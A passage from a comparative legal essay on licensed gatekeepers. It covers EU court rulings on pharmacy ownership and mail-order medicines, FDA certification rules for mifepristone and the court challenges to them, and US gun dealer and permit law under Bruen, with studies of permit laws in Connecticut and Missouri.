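Italy had a larger exception, which let towns own pharmacies and hand their management to companies whose shareholders were not pharmacists. The judges accepted Italy's uncontested evidence that towns kept control by setting detailed rules, appointing directors and retaining the power to end the contract. These directors could prevent shareholders from compromising the independence of employed pharmacists. These controls seem very similar to the system that, according to the same judgment, the Commission had failed to describe. A town that owns a pharmacy has more power over the manager than an inspector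 has over a private owner, but the Italian example showed that employed pharmacists could stay independent under non-pharmacist investors, at least with the right contract.

The judges then let Italy treat these controls as insufficient where the investor was a drug wholesaler. Italy had already repealed its ban on wholesalers in July 2006, before the Commission brought its case. The European Court of Justice still ruled on the ban because it considers the law as it stood when the Commission's deadline for compliance expired.

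### Opticians' shops and contact lenses

The court had been much stricter with Greece four years earlier. Greek law let a company open an optician's shop only if a recognised optician held the authorisation and owned at least half of the company. In *Commission v Greece* (2005), the judges held that Greece could instead protect customers by requiring qualified opticians to be present in each shop, as employees or partners, together with rules on liability and insurance. The judges rejected almost the same alternatives for pharmacies in 2009.

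The European Court of Justice attributed the difference between the two cases to the products. A customer may not notice that a medicine is doing harm, and unjustified sales of medicines waste far more public money than unjustified sales of glasses. Both points are sensible, but they concern the size of the danger, not whether an employed pharmacist is less able than an employed optician to resist an employer. The best reading of the two cases together is probably that a state can reasonably want more certainty when a mistake might kill someone.

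Contact lenses are more like medicines, since a badly fitted or dirty lens can injure the eye. Hungary allowed only specialist shops to sell them, which ruled out online sales. In *Ker-Optika* (2010), the judges accepted that a state may require a qualified person to examine customers, advise them and warn them of the risks, but they rejected the online ban. An eye doctor could examine customers outside the shop, and customers normally needed an examination only before their first lenses. A website could explain how to use and look after the lenses, and Hungary could require the seller to make a qualified optician available to answer questions remotely.

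The judges examined what the licensed intermediary did at each stage of a sale, and they required Hungary to explain why a returning customer needed to visit a shop. Oklahoma won *Lee Optical* without having to show why a customer replacing a lens needed a prescription.

### Medicines by post and fixed prices

DocMorris had first come before the court over its mail-order business. German law banned the sale of medicines by post, and German pharmacists sued to stop the company from supplying customers across the border. In *Deutscher Apothekerverband v 0800 DocMorris* (2003), the court held that Germany could ban mail-order sales of prescription medicines, but not of non-prescription medicines authorised there.

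The judges rejected the ban for non-prescription medicines because a pharmacist could advise customers online or by telephone, and an online shop could make them answer questions before they bought anything. They added that customers at home might have more time to think of questions for the pharmacist. Germany could keep the ban for prescription medicines, because a pharmacy needed to check that a prescription was genuine and that the medicine reached the right person. The judges considered these risks serious enough even though they had no record of frequent forgeries by post. Germany still legalised mail order for prescription medicines in 2004. As with the Italian wholesalers, a state may be able to do without a restriction that a court considers justified.

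Once DocMorris could supply prescriptions, it competed on price by offering bonuses to members of a Parkinson's patients' association, although German law fixed the price of prescription medicines at every pharmacy. In *Deutsche Parkinson Vereinigung* (2016), the European Court of Justice held that fixed prices hindered foreign pharmacies more than German ones. Foreign pharmacies had to sell by post and could not offer advice across a counter, so a low price was one of their few ways to attract customers.

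Germany defended fixed prices on health grounds. It argued that without them, price competition would drive local pharmacies out of business, especially in the countryside, and patients would lose access to emergency supplies and personal advice. The judges wanted evidence that fixed prices led to a better spread of pharmacies, and Germany did not have enough. Some of the material before them suggested that more pharmacies might open where there were few if they could charge higher prices there. The judges held that fixed prices were not a suitable way to protect health, so they did not need to consider whether a milder measure would work.

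The prediction was much like Bavaria's about Traunreut. In both cases the state expected competition to weaken pharmacies and weaker pharmacies to endanger patients, and it lost because it could not support that claim. The 2016 judges declined to accept the state's account of cause and effect without evidence, but they did not overrule the 2009 decisions or deny that states may choose a high level of protection.

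The ruling covered only medicines sent from other EU countries, so German pharmacies remained bound by the fixed prices, as the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2018), pointed out. Foreign companies could now undercut them. One proposal was to restore the complete ban on sending prescription medicines by post. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2017) observed that the draft law was based on a forecast about price competition from abroad, not on any danger in mail order itself. The state would have replaced a price rule it had failed to justify with a stricter measure aimed at the same competition. Germany instead rewrote the price rule in 2020 and put it into its health-insurance law.

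In *Apothekerkammer Nordrhein v DocMorris NV* (February 2025), the European Court of Justice ruled on a later dispute over how DocMorris promoted its bonuses. It held that promoting an immediate discount or payment on prescription medicines in general is not "advertising of medicinal products" under EU law, because the doctor has already chosen the medicine and the customer is choosing only where to buy it. Promoting a voucher for a later purchase is advertising if the customer can spend it on non-prescription medicines, and states may ban such vouchers because they could tempt people to buy medicines they do not need. States may also protect consumers by banning offers of a cash reward of uncertain size for sending in a prescription and taking part in a medication check.

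These distinctions are finer than those in the fixed-price case. The judges could ask what a specific offer would encourage a customer to do, whereas the earlier case involved a forecast about the survival of rural pharmacies. The ruling does not entitle every pharmacy to give discounts, because national price laws are separate from the EU's rules on advertising.

### Precaution and the demand for evidence

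The ownership rulings surprised some lawyers. In *A bitter pill*, Stanley accepted that the court had applied familiar rules but thought it had done so in an unfamiliar way. In Stanley's view, the court had taken an "indulgent line" on milder measures, given weight to small and speculative risks, and delivered a eulogy to professionals. Stanley wondered whether the rulings reflected a special sensitivity about pharmacies or a wider loss of faith in commercial companies.

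*Gutachten zum Fremdbesitzverbot bei Apotheken im Lichte des EU-Rechts*, a legal and economic opinion from the German think tank cep, argues that the ownership ban works like a protectionist measure because it limits the number of suppliers and shields pharmacists from competition. Germany's official economic advisers had also favoured relaxing the ownership rules for years. The suspicion that the German judges voiced in 1958 applies here too, since Saarland's own ministry wanted to admit DocMorris and pharmacists went to court to keep it out.

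The governments that supported Italy, among them France and Spain, gave the best defence of the rule. They argued that only owners with a pharmacist's knowledge and experience would systematically put health before profit. Owners influence things such as which products a pharmacy stocks and how much time staff have for each customer, and an inspector may never see that influence. It would be hard to prove that a patient took a useless medicine because an owner had set a sales target, so a government that waited for proof might wait indefinitely.

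There is also a constitutional argument for caution. In an opinion published by ABDA, the pharmacists' federation, the former German constitutional court judge Di Fabio (2024) examines the model of a pharmacist who is physically present. The opinion draws on the state's duty under the Basic Law to protect life and health, under which the state may not let protection fall below a minimum. A court that strikes down a safeguard too readily could expose patients to harm that the state must prevent. But the duty does not determine which safeguard is needed. A state could fulfil it with employed pharmacists and strict inspections if those work.

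Precaution and the demand for evidence are compatible if they apply to different questions. Precaution helps a state that does not yet know how dangerous a product is, since it would be perverse to make the state wait for deaths before acting. It is a poor substitute for evidence that a particular restriction reduces the danger. In *Deutsche Parkinson*, everyone agreed that people need pharmacies within reach, but Germany lost because it could not show that fixed prices kept pharmacies within reach. Precaution also gives a state more room when a product is new and no country has much experience of it, as in licensing advanced AI, than when other countries have sold it under milder rules for decades.

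On that view, the 2009 rulings were too lenient. Medicines were known to be dangerous, but it was uncertain whether the owner's profession affected how safely a pharmacy dispensed them. Several member states had pharmacies of both kinds or had chosen the other system, so a court could have let Germany and Italy keep their rules for the time being while asking them to compare results. It could also have given some weight to the Italian towns' success in supervising non-pharmacist shareholders, rather than using it only to justify an exception.

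Such a comparison has become easier since Sweden ended its state pharmacy monopoly in July 2009, two months after the rulings, and opened the market to private companies, including those not owned by pharmacists. A court hearing the Saarbrücken case today could ask the German government how Swedish patients have fared since the change.

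## Certified prescribers and pharmacies for mifepristone

European judges had to work out how much evidence a health restriction needs. In the United States, Congress has partly answered that question for dangerous prescription drugs by specifying in a statute when the FDA may require doctors and pharmacists to hold special credentials on top of their ordinary licences. The most heavily litigated example is mifepristone, which ends early pregnancies by blocking a hormone that pregnancy needs. A day or two later, the patient takes a second drug, misoprostol, which makes the uterus contract and empty.

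After *Dobbs*, challenges to the rules mostly concern this statute and the FDA's reasons, not the Constitution. Two judges have found that the FDA failed to justify keeping its certification rules, and an appeals court has found that it probably failed to justify dropping a separate rule that patients collect the drug in person.

### What the statute demands

The FDA can require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy", or REMS, if a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. It must consider six factors: how many people will use the drug, how serious their condition is, how much the drug helps, how long they take it, how serious its side effects are and how often the same problems occur without the drug, and whether the drug is a new molecule. Some strategies involve only a leaflet or special packaging. The strictest measures, called "elements to assure safe use", include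 certifying prescribers or pharmacies and allowing only clinics to dispense the drug. *Memorandum Opinion* (Ballou, 2026), by the federal judge in a Virginia case, cites a count of 73 drugs with a REMS among more than 20,000 approved drugs.

The FDA may impose one of the strict elements only if it would otherwise refuse to approve the drug or would withdraw it. Congress therefore treated these gatekeepers as an alternative to a ban. If a drug is acceptable on an ordinary prescription, the FDA should leave it there. Each element must also meet four conditions:

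- It must be commensurate with a specific serious risk that the drug's label lists.
- It must not unduly burden patients' access, particularly for people who are seriously ill or live far from health care.
- It must minimise the burden on the health system, as far as practicable.
- It must match the elements for other drugs with similar serious risks, again as far as practicable.

This is close to the European proportionality test, including its demand for consistency. But under arbitrary-and-capricious review, an American judge examines the FDA's reasoning and does not decide whether the restriction is proportionate. The judge can also uphold the restriction only on the reasons the FDA gave at the time, whereas the justices in *Lee Optical* could supply reasons for Oklahoma's law themselves.

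### How the rules changed

When the FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, only physicians could prescribe it or supervise its prescription, and only in the first 49 days of pregnancy. Patients had to make three visits. Prescribers had to certify their abilities, dispense the drug in a clinic, office or hospital, and sign an agreement with the patient that set out the risks. In 2007, Congress created risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) and automatically converted these restrictions into one. The FDA formally approved mifepristone's REMS in 2011 and kept it after a review in 2013.

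In 2016, the FDA extended mifepristone's approved use to 70 days of pregnancy, let other licensed clinicians such as nurse practitioners prescribe it, and cut the required visits from three to one. It also stopped requiring prescribers to report serious complications other than deaths. The FDA's scientific reviewers wanted to drop the patient agreement form too, because clinicians already counselled patients and obtained their consent. The commissioner overruled them, saying only that the form would not interfere with access and would help ensure that patients understood the risks.

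In July 2020, during the pandemic, a federal court in Maryland stopped the FDA from enforcing the in-person dispensing requirement. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2021. In April 2021, the FDA announced that it would not enforce the requirement during the emergency, so patients could receive the drug by post. It also agreed to review the whole REMS because of a lawsuit in Hawaii. After the review, the FDA removed the in-person dispensing requirement, kept prescriber certification and the patient agreement, and added certification for pharmacies. It announced these changes in December 2021 and made them final in January 2023.

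Under the 2023 rules, a patient can get mifepristone without visiting a clinic but still needs a certified prescriber and a certified pharmacy. The prescriber signs a form confirming that they can date a pregnancy, diagnose an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb, for which mifepristone is unsuitable), and provide or arrange surgery if something goes wrong. The prescriber must send the form to every pharmacy that will fill the prescriptions. The pharmacy checks the form, tracks each shipment, and contacts the prescriber if the drug will take more than four days to arrive.

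### Safety without a clinic visit

Mifepristone has a long safety record. About 5.6 million American women used it for abortions between September 2000 and June 2022, and each major complication generally affected far fewer than 0.1 percent of them, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The Virginia clinics cited an analysis that found 0.65 deaths per 100,000 medication abortions, compared with 2 per 100,000 patients who took penicillin. But supporters of the restrictions could credit them for these low rates, because nearly all of the 5.6 million women got the drug from certified prescribers and, for most of the period, had to collect it in person.

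Studies of patients who got the drug without a visit are more useful. *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no-test medical abortion* (Aiken et al., 2021) compared about 52,000 abortions in England and Wales before and after the pandemic change that let patients receive the pills without attending a clinic. Serious complications affected no more than 0.04 percent of patients under either system. *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) tracked 6,034 abortions provided by virtual clinics. Serious complications followed 0.25 percent of them, and emergency-department visits followed 1.3 percent.

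The FDA had less evidence in 2021. The manufacturers reviewed complications reported while the in-person rule was suspended and found no clear sign that the suspension had caused any, and the FDA agreed. The agency also admitted that the published studies could not establish the safety of mail delivery on their own, and that some suggested more frequent emergency or urgent-care visits. According to the drug's label, 2.9 to 4.6 percent of patients who got it in person needed emergency care. Upadhyay's 1.3 percent comes from different patients, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it gives no sign that mail delivery made outcomes worse.

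The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, claimed in a self-published 2025 report that 10.9 percent of patients who took mifepristone suffered a serious adverse event. Its count included ectopic pregnancies, which the drug does not cause. The ACLU, which supports access to mifepristone, says on its case page *State of Louisiana v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that more than 260 researchers have denounced the report.

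The evidence for dropping the clinic visit is good. There is less evidence about certification, because the American virtual clinics had to use certified prescribers and the English study covered specialist abortion providers. The best evidence comes from Canada, which made mifepristone an ordinary prescription drug in 2017. *Abortion Safety and Use with Normally Prescribed Mifepristone in Canada* (Schummers et al., 2021) found that medication abortions then became much more common in Ontario, while the rate of severe complications from abortion stayed at around 0.03 to 0.04 percent. The study shows that abortion remained very safe without certification, but it compared that period with the years before mifepristone was available at all, so it doesn't directly compare certified prescribers with uncertified ones.

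*Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a randomised trial that tested the patient agreement more directly. Some patients took a knowledge test on medication abortion after reviewing and signing the form, and others took it before. Both groups showed the same level of knowledge.

### Three rulings on certification

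In its *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington ruled against several states that wanted fewer restrictions. Judge Thomas Rice held that the FDA had considered the important aspects of the problem and reached a reasonable conclusion. The FDA had ignored the Canadian study because it appeared after the review's cut-off date of July 2021, and Rice accepted this, Courthouse News reported. Justice Department lawyers had argued that the 2023 rules were less burdensome than any earlier rules, and that the FDA had never concluded that the drug was safe without a REMS.

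In Whole Woman's Health Alliance's *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), the clinics in the Virginia case objected that Rice had deferred to the FDA without checking whether the agency had followed the statute. Judges in Hawaii (October 2025) and Virginia (July 2026) did check, and both ruled against the FDA.

Both judges criticised the FDA's defence of prescriber certification. The agency kept the requirement because it had found no studies comparing prescribers who had the listed qualifications with prescribers who did not. But American prescribers had always needed those qualifications, so nobody in the United States could have done such a study. The Hawaii court observed that this reasoning would make the requirement self-perpetuating. The court also distinguished having a skill from signing a form about it. The FDA had not said whether it thought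 clinicians who lacked the skills would prescribe the drug anyway, or whether many clinicians lacked them.

The Canadian study came closest to the evidence the FDA wanted. The challengers sent an abstract in the summer of 2021, which the FDA excluded because an abstract does not allow a full review of the methods. The complete study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 8 December, eight days before the FDA announced its decision and more than a year before it made the rules final. A review needs a cut-off date to finish, as Rice accepted, but the Hawaii court found that the FDA had examined other late studies, including one an official noticed in a journal's email newsletter on the day of the final decision.

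The FDA also limited its review to "objective safety data", which excluded statements from medical associations and most evidence about access. But it made an exception for surveys suggesting that more clinicians would start prescribing, and used that prediction to justify keeping the forms. In one of those surveys, nine percent of the clinicians who did not offer medication abortion blamed the certification requirement. The FDA did not discuss that figure, although the statute required it to consider burdens on access.

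Ballou went further than the Hawaii court on the burden of proof. The FDA had kept the patient agreement partly because the literature did not support removing it. Ballou held that this reversed the burden, because the statute allows a strict element only if the FDA would withdraw the drug without it. The Hawaii court thought this condition must require something beyond the ordinary weighing of benefits and risks, but did not decide what.

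They also differed on which drugs to compare. Ballou relied on penicillin and on Korlym, a brand of mifepristone that treats Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. Patients take Korlym at higher doses and for longer, yet it has no REMS. The Hawaii court noted that the fourth condition might refer only to drugs that already have strict elements, which would rule out both examples. The court didn't have to choose a reading, because the FDA had not discussed the condition. Korlym is a weaker comparison than Ballou suggested, because the main risks of a medication abortion are heavy bleeding and infection, which also occur after miscarriages and surgical abortions, and few Korlym patients are pregnant. The FDA could probably have explained this difference.

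### The ruling against mail delivery

Louisiana, which bans most abortions, attacked the 2023 rules from the other side. It sued in October 2025 to restore in-person dispensing. The trial judge thought the state would probably win but left the rules in force and paused the case while the FDA conducted a new review. On 1 May 2026, the Fifth Circuit suspended the 2023 rules nationwide, in an order reproduced in Danco Laboratories' *Appendix to Application to Stay the Judgment* (2026). (Danco makes the brand-name drug.)

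The Fifth Circuit had two main objections. First, the FDA had relied on the small number of complications in its reporting database after it had stopped requiring prescribers to report anything except deaths. Manufacturers still had to report the complications they learned of, but the judges thought manufacturers had little ability to track patients. Second, the FDA had relied on studies that, by its own account, did not establish that mail delivery was safe. The FDA didn't defend its reasoning, and had already conceded a "lack of adequate consideration" behind its earlier approvals.

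In *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's order on hold on 14 May without giving reasons. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. Alito argued that the manufacturers had not shown irreparable harm, partly because the FDA showed no sign of enforcing the in-person rule again. Mail delivery can continue until the Fifth Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request to hear the case.

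In September, a Fifth Circuit panel questioned whether Louisiana was entitled to sue, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*. The state bases its right to sue partly on $92,000 that Medicaid, the public insurance programme, spent on emergency care for two women. In 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a similar challenge from doctors who opposed abortion, because they did not prescribe the drug and the rules did not injure them. Clinics that prescribe the drug can sue much more easily, since the rules apply to them directly. The Fifth Circuit panel had not ruled by early October.

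Both sides have faulted the FDA for treating a shortage of evidence as a reason to drop one restriction but keep others. The Fifth Circuit criticised it for inferring from the few reported complications that patients did not need to visit a clinic, and the judges in Hawaii and Virginia criticised it for inferring from a lack of comparative studies that prescribers still needed certificates.

The criticisms differ in strength. The FDA had some evidence about mail delivery, including experience from the pandemic, while its case for certification rested largely on the lack of a study that could not exist. The statute also requires the FDA to justify a strict element, so a lack of evidence should usually count against the restriction. The Fifth Circuit did not discuss the four conditions when it explained why Louisiana was likely to win. But it was right that the FDA must give good reasons for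 removing a safeguard as well as for imposing one.

### Why the restrictions survived two defeats

A patient in Hawaii or Virginia still needs a certified prescriber, because both judges declared the 2023 rules unlawful without suspending them. Neither judge decided that mifepristone was safe without a REMS. The Hawaii court sent the matter back to the FDA, and Ballou will do the same after he resolves the clinics' constitutional claims. The FDA may then adopt the same rules again with better reasons.

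Striking down the 2023 rules would not have widened access either. As Alito pointed out, suspending them would bring back the previous REMS, which required patients to collect the drug in person. The challengers in Hawaii did not ask the court to strike the rules down, perhaps for that reason. In *Carey*, by contrast, no older rule took effect once the Supreme Court had struck down New York's. Mifepristone would be freed from certification only if a court held that the statute does not allow a REMS for it, or if the FDA decided that itself.

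The FDA expects results from a new safety study by mid-December 2026 and a report by March 2027, according to its *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026). It will decide whether to change the rules only after that. The study compares about 100,000 women who used mifepristone with a group of similar size, and the FDA is also searching the data for unknown risks. The Hawaii and Virginia rulings now require the FDA to apply the six factors, compare mifepristone with certain other drugs, read more widely, and consider the views of patients, providers and pharmacists before imposing strict elements.

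The FDA specifies only one comparison, with surgical abortion. That will help show how dangerous the drug is, but not whether certification or a clinic visit makes it safer. To find that out, the FDA would have to compare patients who got mifepristone in different ways.

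## Guns sold through licensed dealers and to permit holders

The mifepristone cases depended on how well the FDA had assessed the safety evidence. In American gun cases, judges compare a restriction with much older laws and give little weight to evidence that it saves lives. The health rationale would otherwise be strong, because guns kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. More than half of those deaths are suicides, where a restriction protects the buyer, and most of the rest are homicides, where it protects other people.

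### What dealers check and which sales escape

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence. A licensed dealer must check the buyer's identity, collect and keep a form the buyer fills in, and contact a national background-check system that Congress ordered in 1993. The system searches for records that disqualify a buyer, such as a felony conviction or certain domestic-violence restraining orders.

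A gun dealer uses far less judgment than a prescriber. Dealers must refuse a sale if they have good reason to think the buyer is disqualified, but otherwise they just submit the buyer's name for a background check. If no answer comes within three business days, federal law generally lets the dealer hand over the gun. The man who killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015 got his pistol that way, although the FBI later admitted that his drug record should have stopped the sale.

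Some states also require a permit. The buyer applies to the police, who run their own check and may require fingerprints or a safety course. The buyer then shows the permit to the seller.

Many sales involve neither a dealer nor a permit. Someone who occasionally sells a gun from a personal collection is not in the business of selling guns, so federal law requires no licence and no background check. Some states close this gap, but many do not. Miller, Hepburn and Azrael (2017), in *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks*, surveyed gun owners and found that 22 percent of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a check. The figure was about half for private purchases. People can also avoid these controls through theft and illegal sales.

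Home-assembly kits were another way to avoid background checks. Companies sold nearly complete sets of pistol parts without serial numbers or checks, arguing that a box of parts was not yet a firearm. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 untraceable home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The federal agency that licenses dealers responded in 2022 with a rule that treated many kits as firearms, requiring their sellers to hold licences and run checks.

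The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The 1968 statute covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Someone who had never seen one popular kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. Justice Neil Gorsuch compared such a kit to an IKEA table, which people call a table even before they assemble it.

The case concerned the meaning of the statute, not the Second Amendment. The challengers had contested the whole rule, so the government needed only to show that some kits counted as guns. The Court did not decide how unfinished a product must be before it stops counting as a gun. The rule applied to sellers and did not cover people who make guns from raw materials for their own use.

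### A test based on history

The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this right belongs to individuals and struck down Washington's near-total ban on keeping a handgun at home. *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) then set out how judges should test gun laws, and the Court restated the method in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026).

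A judge first asks whether the law restricts the people in keeping or carrying weapons customarily used for attack or defence. If so, the law is presumptively unconstitutional. The government can still save the law by showing that it fits the historical understanding of the right, usually by pointing to similar old laws. The judge considers how many places had those laws, how widely people accepted them, and whether they restricted guns in a similar way and for a similar reason. The government needs a historical analogue but not a "historical twin", as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* explains.

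Lower courts still tended to look for early laws that closely matched modern ones. One appeals court struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders because it found no such match. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) and told judges to look for the principles behind the old laws. Early laws let magistrates make people suspected of planning violence post a bond, and jail people who terrorised others with weapons. The Court drew from these laws the principle that the state may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety.

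That principle has limits. In June 2026, the Court held that the federal ban on gun possession by users of illegal drugs was unconstitutional as applied to a regular marijuana user. The government had relied on old laws about habitual drunkards. *Case Summary* (Dixon, 2026) reports that the Court thought those laws differed too much in purpose and operation to justify disarming such users as a class. The ruling affects licensed sellers because the background check enforces the federal list of disqualified people.

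### Why saving lives is no defence

Under each of the other tests, a public benefit can help a restriction survive. A hypothetical benefit was enough to uphold Oklahoma's eyeglass law, and proof of a benefit can be enough even under strict scrutiny. Under *Bruen*, a state cannot justify a gun law by its benefits. It could prove that its permit law prevents a hundred murders a year and still lose if no historical tradition supports the law.

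The reason comes from *Heller*. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, was willing to assume that the amendment protected a gun in the home, but would still have upheld Washington's ban as a suitable way to protect public safety. The majority replied that the people who adopted the amendment had already weighed those interests, and that a right is worth little if judges can weigh them again in every case. Judges still compare a law's purpose with the purposes of older laws, but they do not consider its measured effect.

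This gives gun owners some protection against judges who dislike guns. But it also ties modern governments to the choices of legislatures that had no police forces, computerised records or semi-automatic pistols, and that may have left guns unregulated for reasons unrelated to the right. *Bruen* partly allows for this by calling for a "more nuanced approach" to new social problems and dramatic changes in technology, but it gives judges little guidance on how to apply one.

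The test can also protect an ineffective law, because proving that a restriction is useless doesn't help challengers if it has a good historical match.

### Conditions on sale and permits on fixed criteria

Laws requiring guns to be sold through licensed dealers are easier to defend under this test than the history alone might suggest. *Heller* listed several kinds of law that it did not call into question, including "conditions and qualifications on the commercial sale of arms". It described these laws as presumptively lawful but didn't explain why, or what a condition on sale may include. A duty to keep records clearly qualifies, but a condition that made guns almost impossible to buy presumably would not, since otherwise a state could use the exception to abolish the right.

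The Court made a similar concession for permits in *Bruen*. New York had required people who wanted to carry a concealed handgun to convince officials that they had a special need for self-protection. The Court struck down that requirement, but said in a footnote that its reasoning did not threaten the "shall-issue" systems of 43 other states. In those systems, an official must grant the permit to anyone who meets set criteria, which often include a background check or a safety course. The Court approved of "narrow, objective, and definite standards", a phrase from earlier rulings on the licensing of speech and religion. It left room to challenge shall-issue systems if long waits or very high fees kept ordinary people from exercising their right.

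Fixed criteria prevent officials from refusing permits to people they dislike, but they also limit how well permits can screen out dangerous buyers, because a criminal record is poor evidence of what an applicant plans to do. A police chief with wide discretion could in theory act on a neighbour's warning or a disturbing interview, but could just as easily act on prejudice. The Court preferred a system that misses some dangerous buyers to one in which officials can refuse anyone.

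### Maryland's handgun licence

*Bruen* concerned permits to carry a gun in public. Requiring a permit to buy a gun is arguably more intrusive, because someone without a permit may be unable to keep a gun even at home.

Maryland requires most residents to get a handgun qualification license before they buy a handgun. Applicants submit fingerprints, pass a background check and take a four-hour course that includes firing a gun. The state can take up to 30 days to decide. It charges $50, and the course costs several hundred dollars, according to *En Banc Fourth Circuit Upholds Maryland’s Handgun Qualification License Requirement* (2024), an article from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which supported the legal challenge to the requirement.

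A panel of the Fourth Circuit struck down the law in November 2023. It thought Maryland had found no historical tradition to justify making people follow "a long and winding path" to a handgun, as Maryland Matters' *Federal appeals court finds Maryland handgun qualification law unconstitutional* reported. Maryland asked the full court to rehear the case and argued in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2023) that the law's criteria were objective and left officials no discretion.

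The full court upheld the law by fourteen votes to two in *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Wes Moore* (2024). Judge Barbara Milano Keenan reasoned that *Bruen* had accepted some delay as part of any shall-issue system, so a temporary wait did not by itself violate the right. The majority held that such laws are presumptively constitutional and that the challengers had to show that this one infringed the right. Because they had not, Maryland didn't need to cite historical laws to justify it. The two dissenters called this a "contrived reading" of the Second Amendment, The Baltimore Banner reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025, which left the licence requirement in place.

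The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in September 2026. Hawaii requires handgun buyers to use their permit within 30 days and to bring the gun in for inspection. The full-court panel upheld both rules as modest procedural burdens within a shall-issue system. Kostas Moros of the Second Amendment Foundation objected that the judges had used one footnote to move the burden of proof from the government to gun owners (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions*).

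Moros has a point. In the footnote, the Court reassured states about carry permits that were not before it, and *Wolford* repeated only three months before the Hawaii ruling that the government must justify any law within the amendment's plain text. But the appeals courts' result is easier to defend than their reasoning. If a state may check the records of everyone who wants to carry a gun in a shopping street, it would be strange if it could not check them before the purchase. Courts should probably ask instead whether a particular permit costs so much or takes so long that ordinary people give up. Answering that requires evidence about applicants, which neither presumption supplies.

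### Oregon's Measure 114

Oregon voters approved Measure 114 in November 2022 with 50.6 percent of the vote. It requires a permit for almost every gun purchase and bans magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Opponents sued at once, and the permit system has never taken effect. But background checks in Oregon in the month of the vote were 153 percent higher than a year earlier, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court upholds most of Measure 114 gun law* (2026). A restriction that buyers expect may increase the number of guns in homes before it takes effect.

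A county judge held that Oregon's Measure 114 violated the state constitution, but the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Arnold v. Kotek* (2025). On 3 December 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court upheld most of the measure by six votes to one (McNamara, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court Upholds Most of Measure 114 Gun Law*). The judges applied the state constitution's right to bear arms, which has its own test, so the ruling does not interpret *Bruen*.

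They nevertheless set a similar limit. The measure required applicants to complete a safety course and show an examiner, in person, that they could handle a gun. The court struck down both requirements because nobody could lawfully get a gun without meeting them, yet they "lack any objective standards for assessment", according to the opinion quoted in Law Officer's *Oregon Gun Law Upheld, Including 10-Round Magazine Ban* (2026). Without such standards, an examiner could have failed every applicant. The court left the legislature free to try again with proper standards.

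The surviving criteria still require judgement. A sheriff or police chief must decide whether there are reasonable grounds to think that applicants are likely to be a danger to themselves or others, based on their mental state and any past pattern of violence or threats. This standard is much less definite than a conviction, and two sheriffs could read the same history differently. The judges had no actual refusals to examine because the challengers attacked the law as a whole before anyone had applied for a permit. An applicant refused a permit on this ground could bring a stronger case.

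The court also upheld the measure's requirement that dealers wait for an approval number before completing a sale, however long the background check takes. Previously, Oregon dealers could complete a sale if the state police had not finished the check by the end of the next business day. The change shifts the risk of a slow check from the public to the buyer. If the police fall far behind, the requirement could work like a ban, and the judges said that buyers could challenge such delays once the law was in force.

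The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4145* (2026) moved the start of Measure 114's permit requirement from March 2026 to 1 January 2028. A federal judge held in 2023 that the measure was consistent with the Second Amendment, and that ruling was on appeal to the Ninth Circuit in March 2025, according to AmmoLand's *Oregon Appeals Court Panel Says Anti-gun Measure 114 is Constitutional* (2025). The Ninth Circuit's Hawaii decision should help Oregon defend the permits in that court.

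### What happened in Connecticut and Missouri

The FDA had no American comparison between certified and uncertified prescribers. Researchers studying gun permits can come closer to a direct comparison, because Connecticut introduced a permit requirement and Missouri abolished one.

From October 1995, Connecticut required handgun buyers to apply to the local police in person, pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training. It also raised the minimum age from 18 to 21. In *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) used a method called synthetic control to estimate how many gun homicides the state would have had without the law. They compared Connecticut with a mixture of other states, weighted so that its gun homicides before 1995 closely tracked Connecticut's. Over the law's first ten years,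 Connecticut had about 40 percent fewer gun homicides than the mixture. Homicides by other means did not show a similar fall, which is some evidence that a general decline in violence was not the explanation.

From 1921, Missouri required a permit to buy a handgun from either a dealer or a private seller. The state repealed this requirement in August 2007. In *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (2014), Webster, Crifasi and Vernick compared the change in homicides in Missouri with changes in other states, controlling for factors such as unemployment, policing and imprisonment. They estimated that the repeal raised gun homicides by roughly a quarter, and found no similar rise in other homicides.

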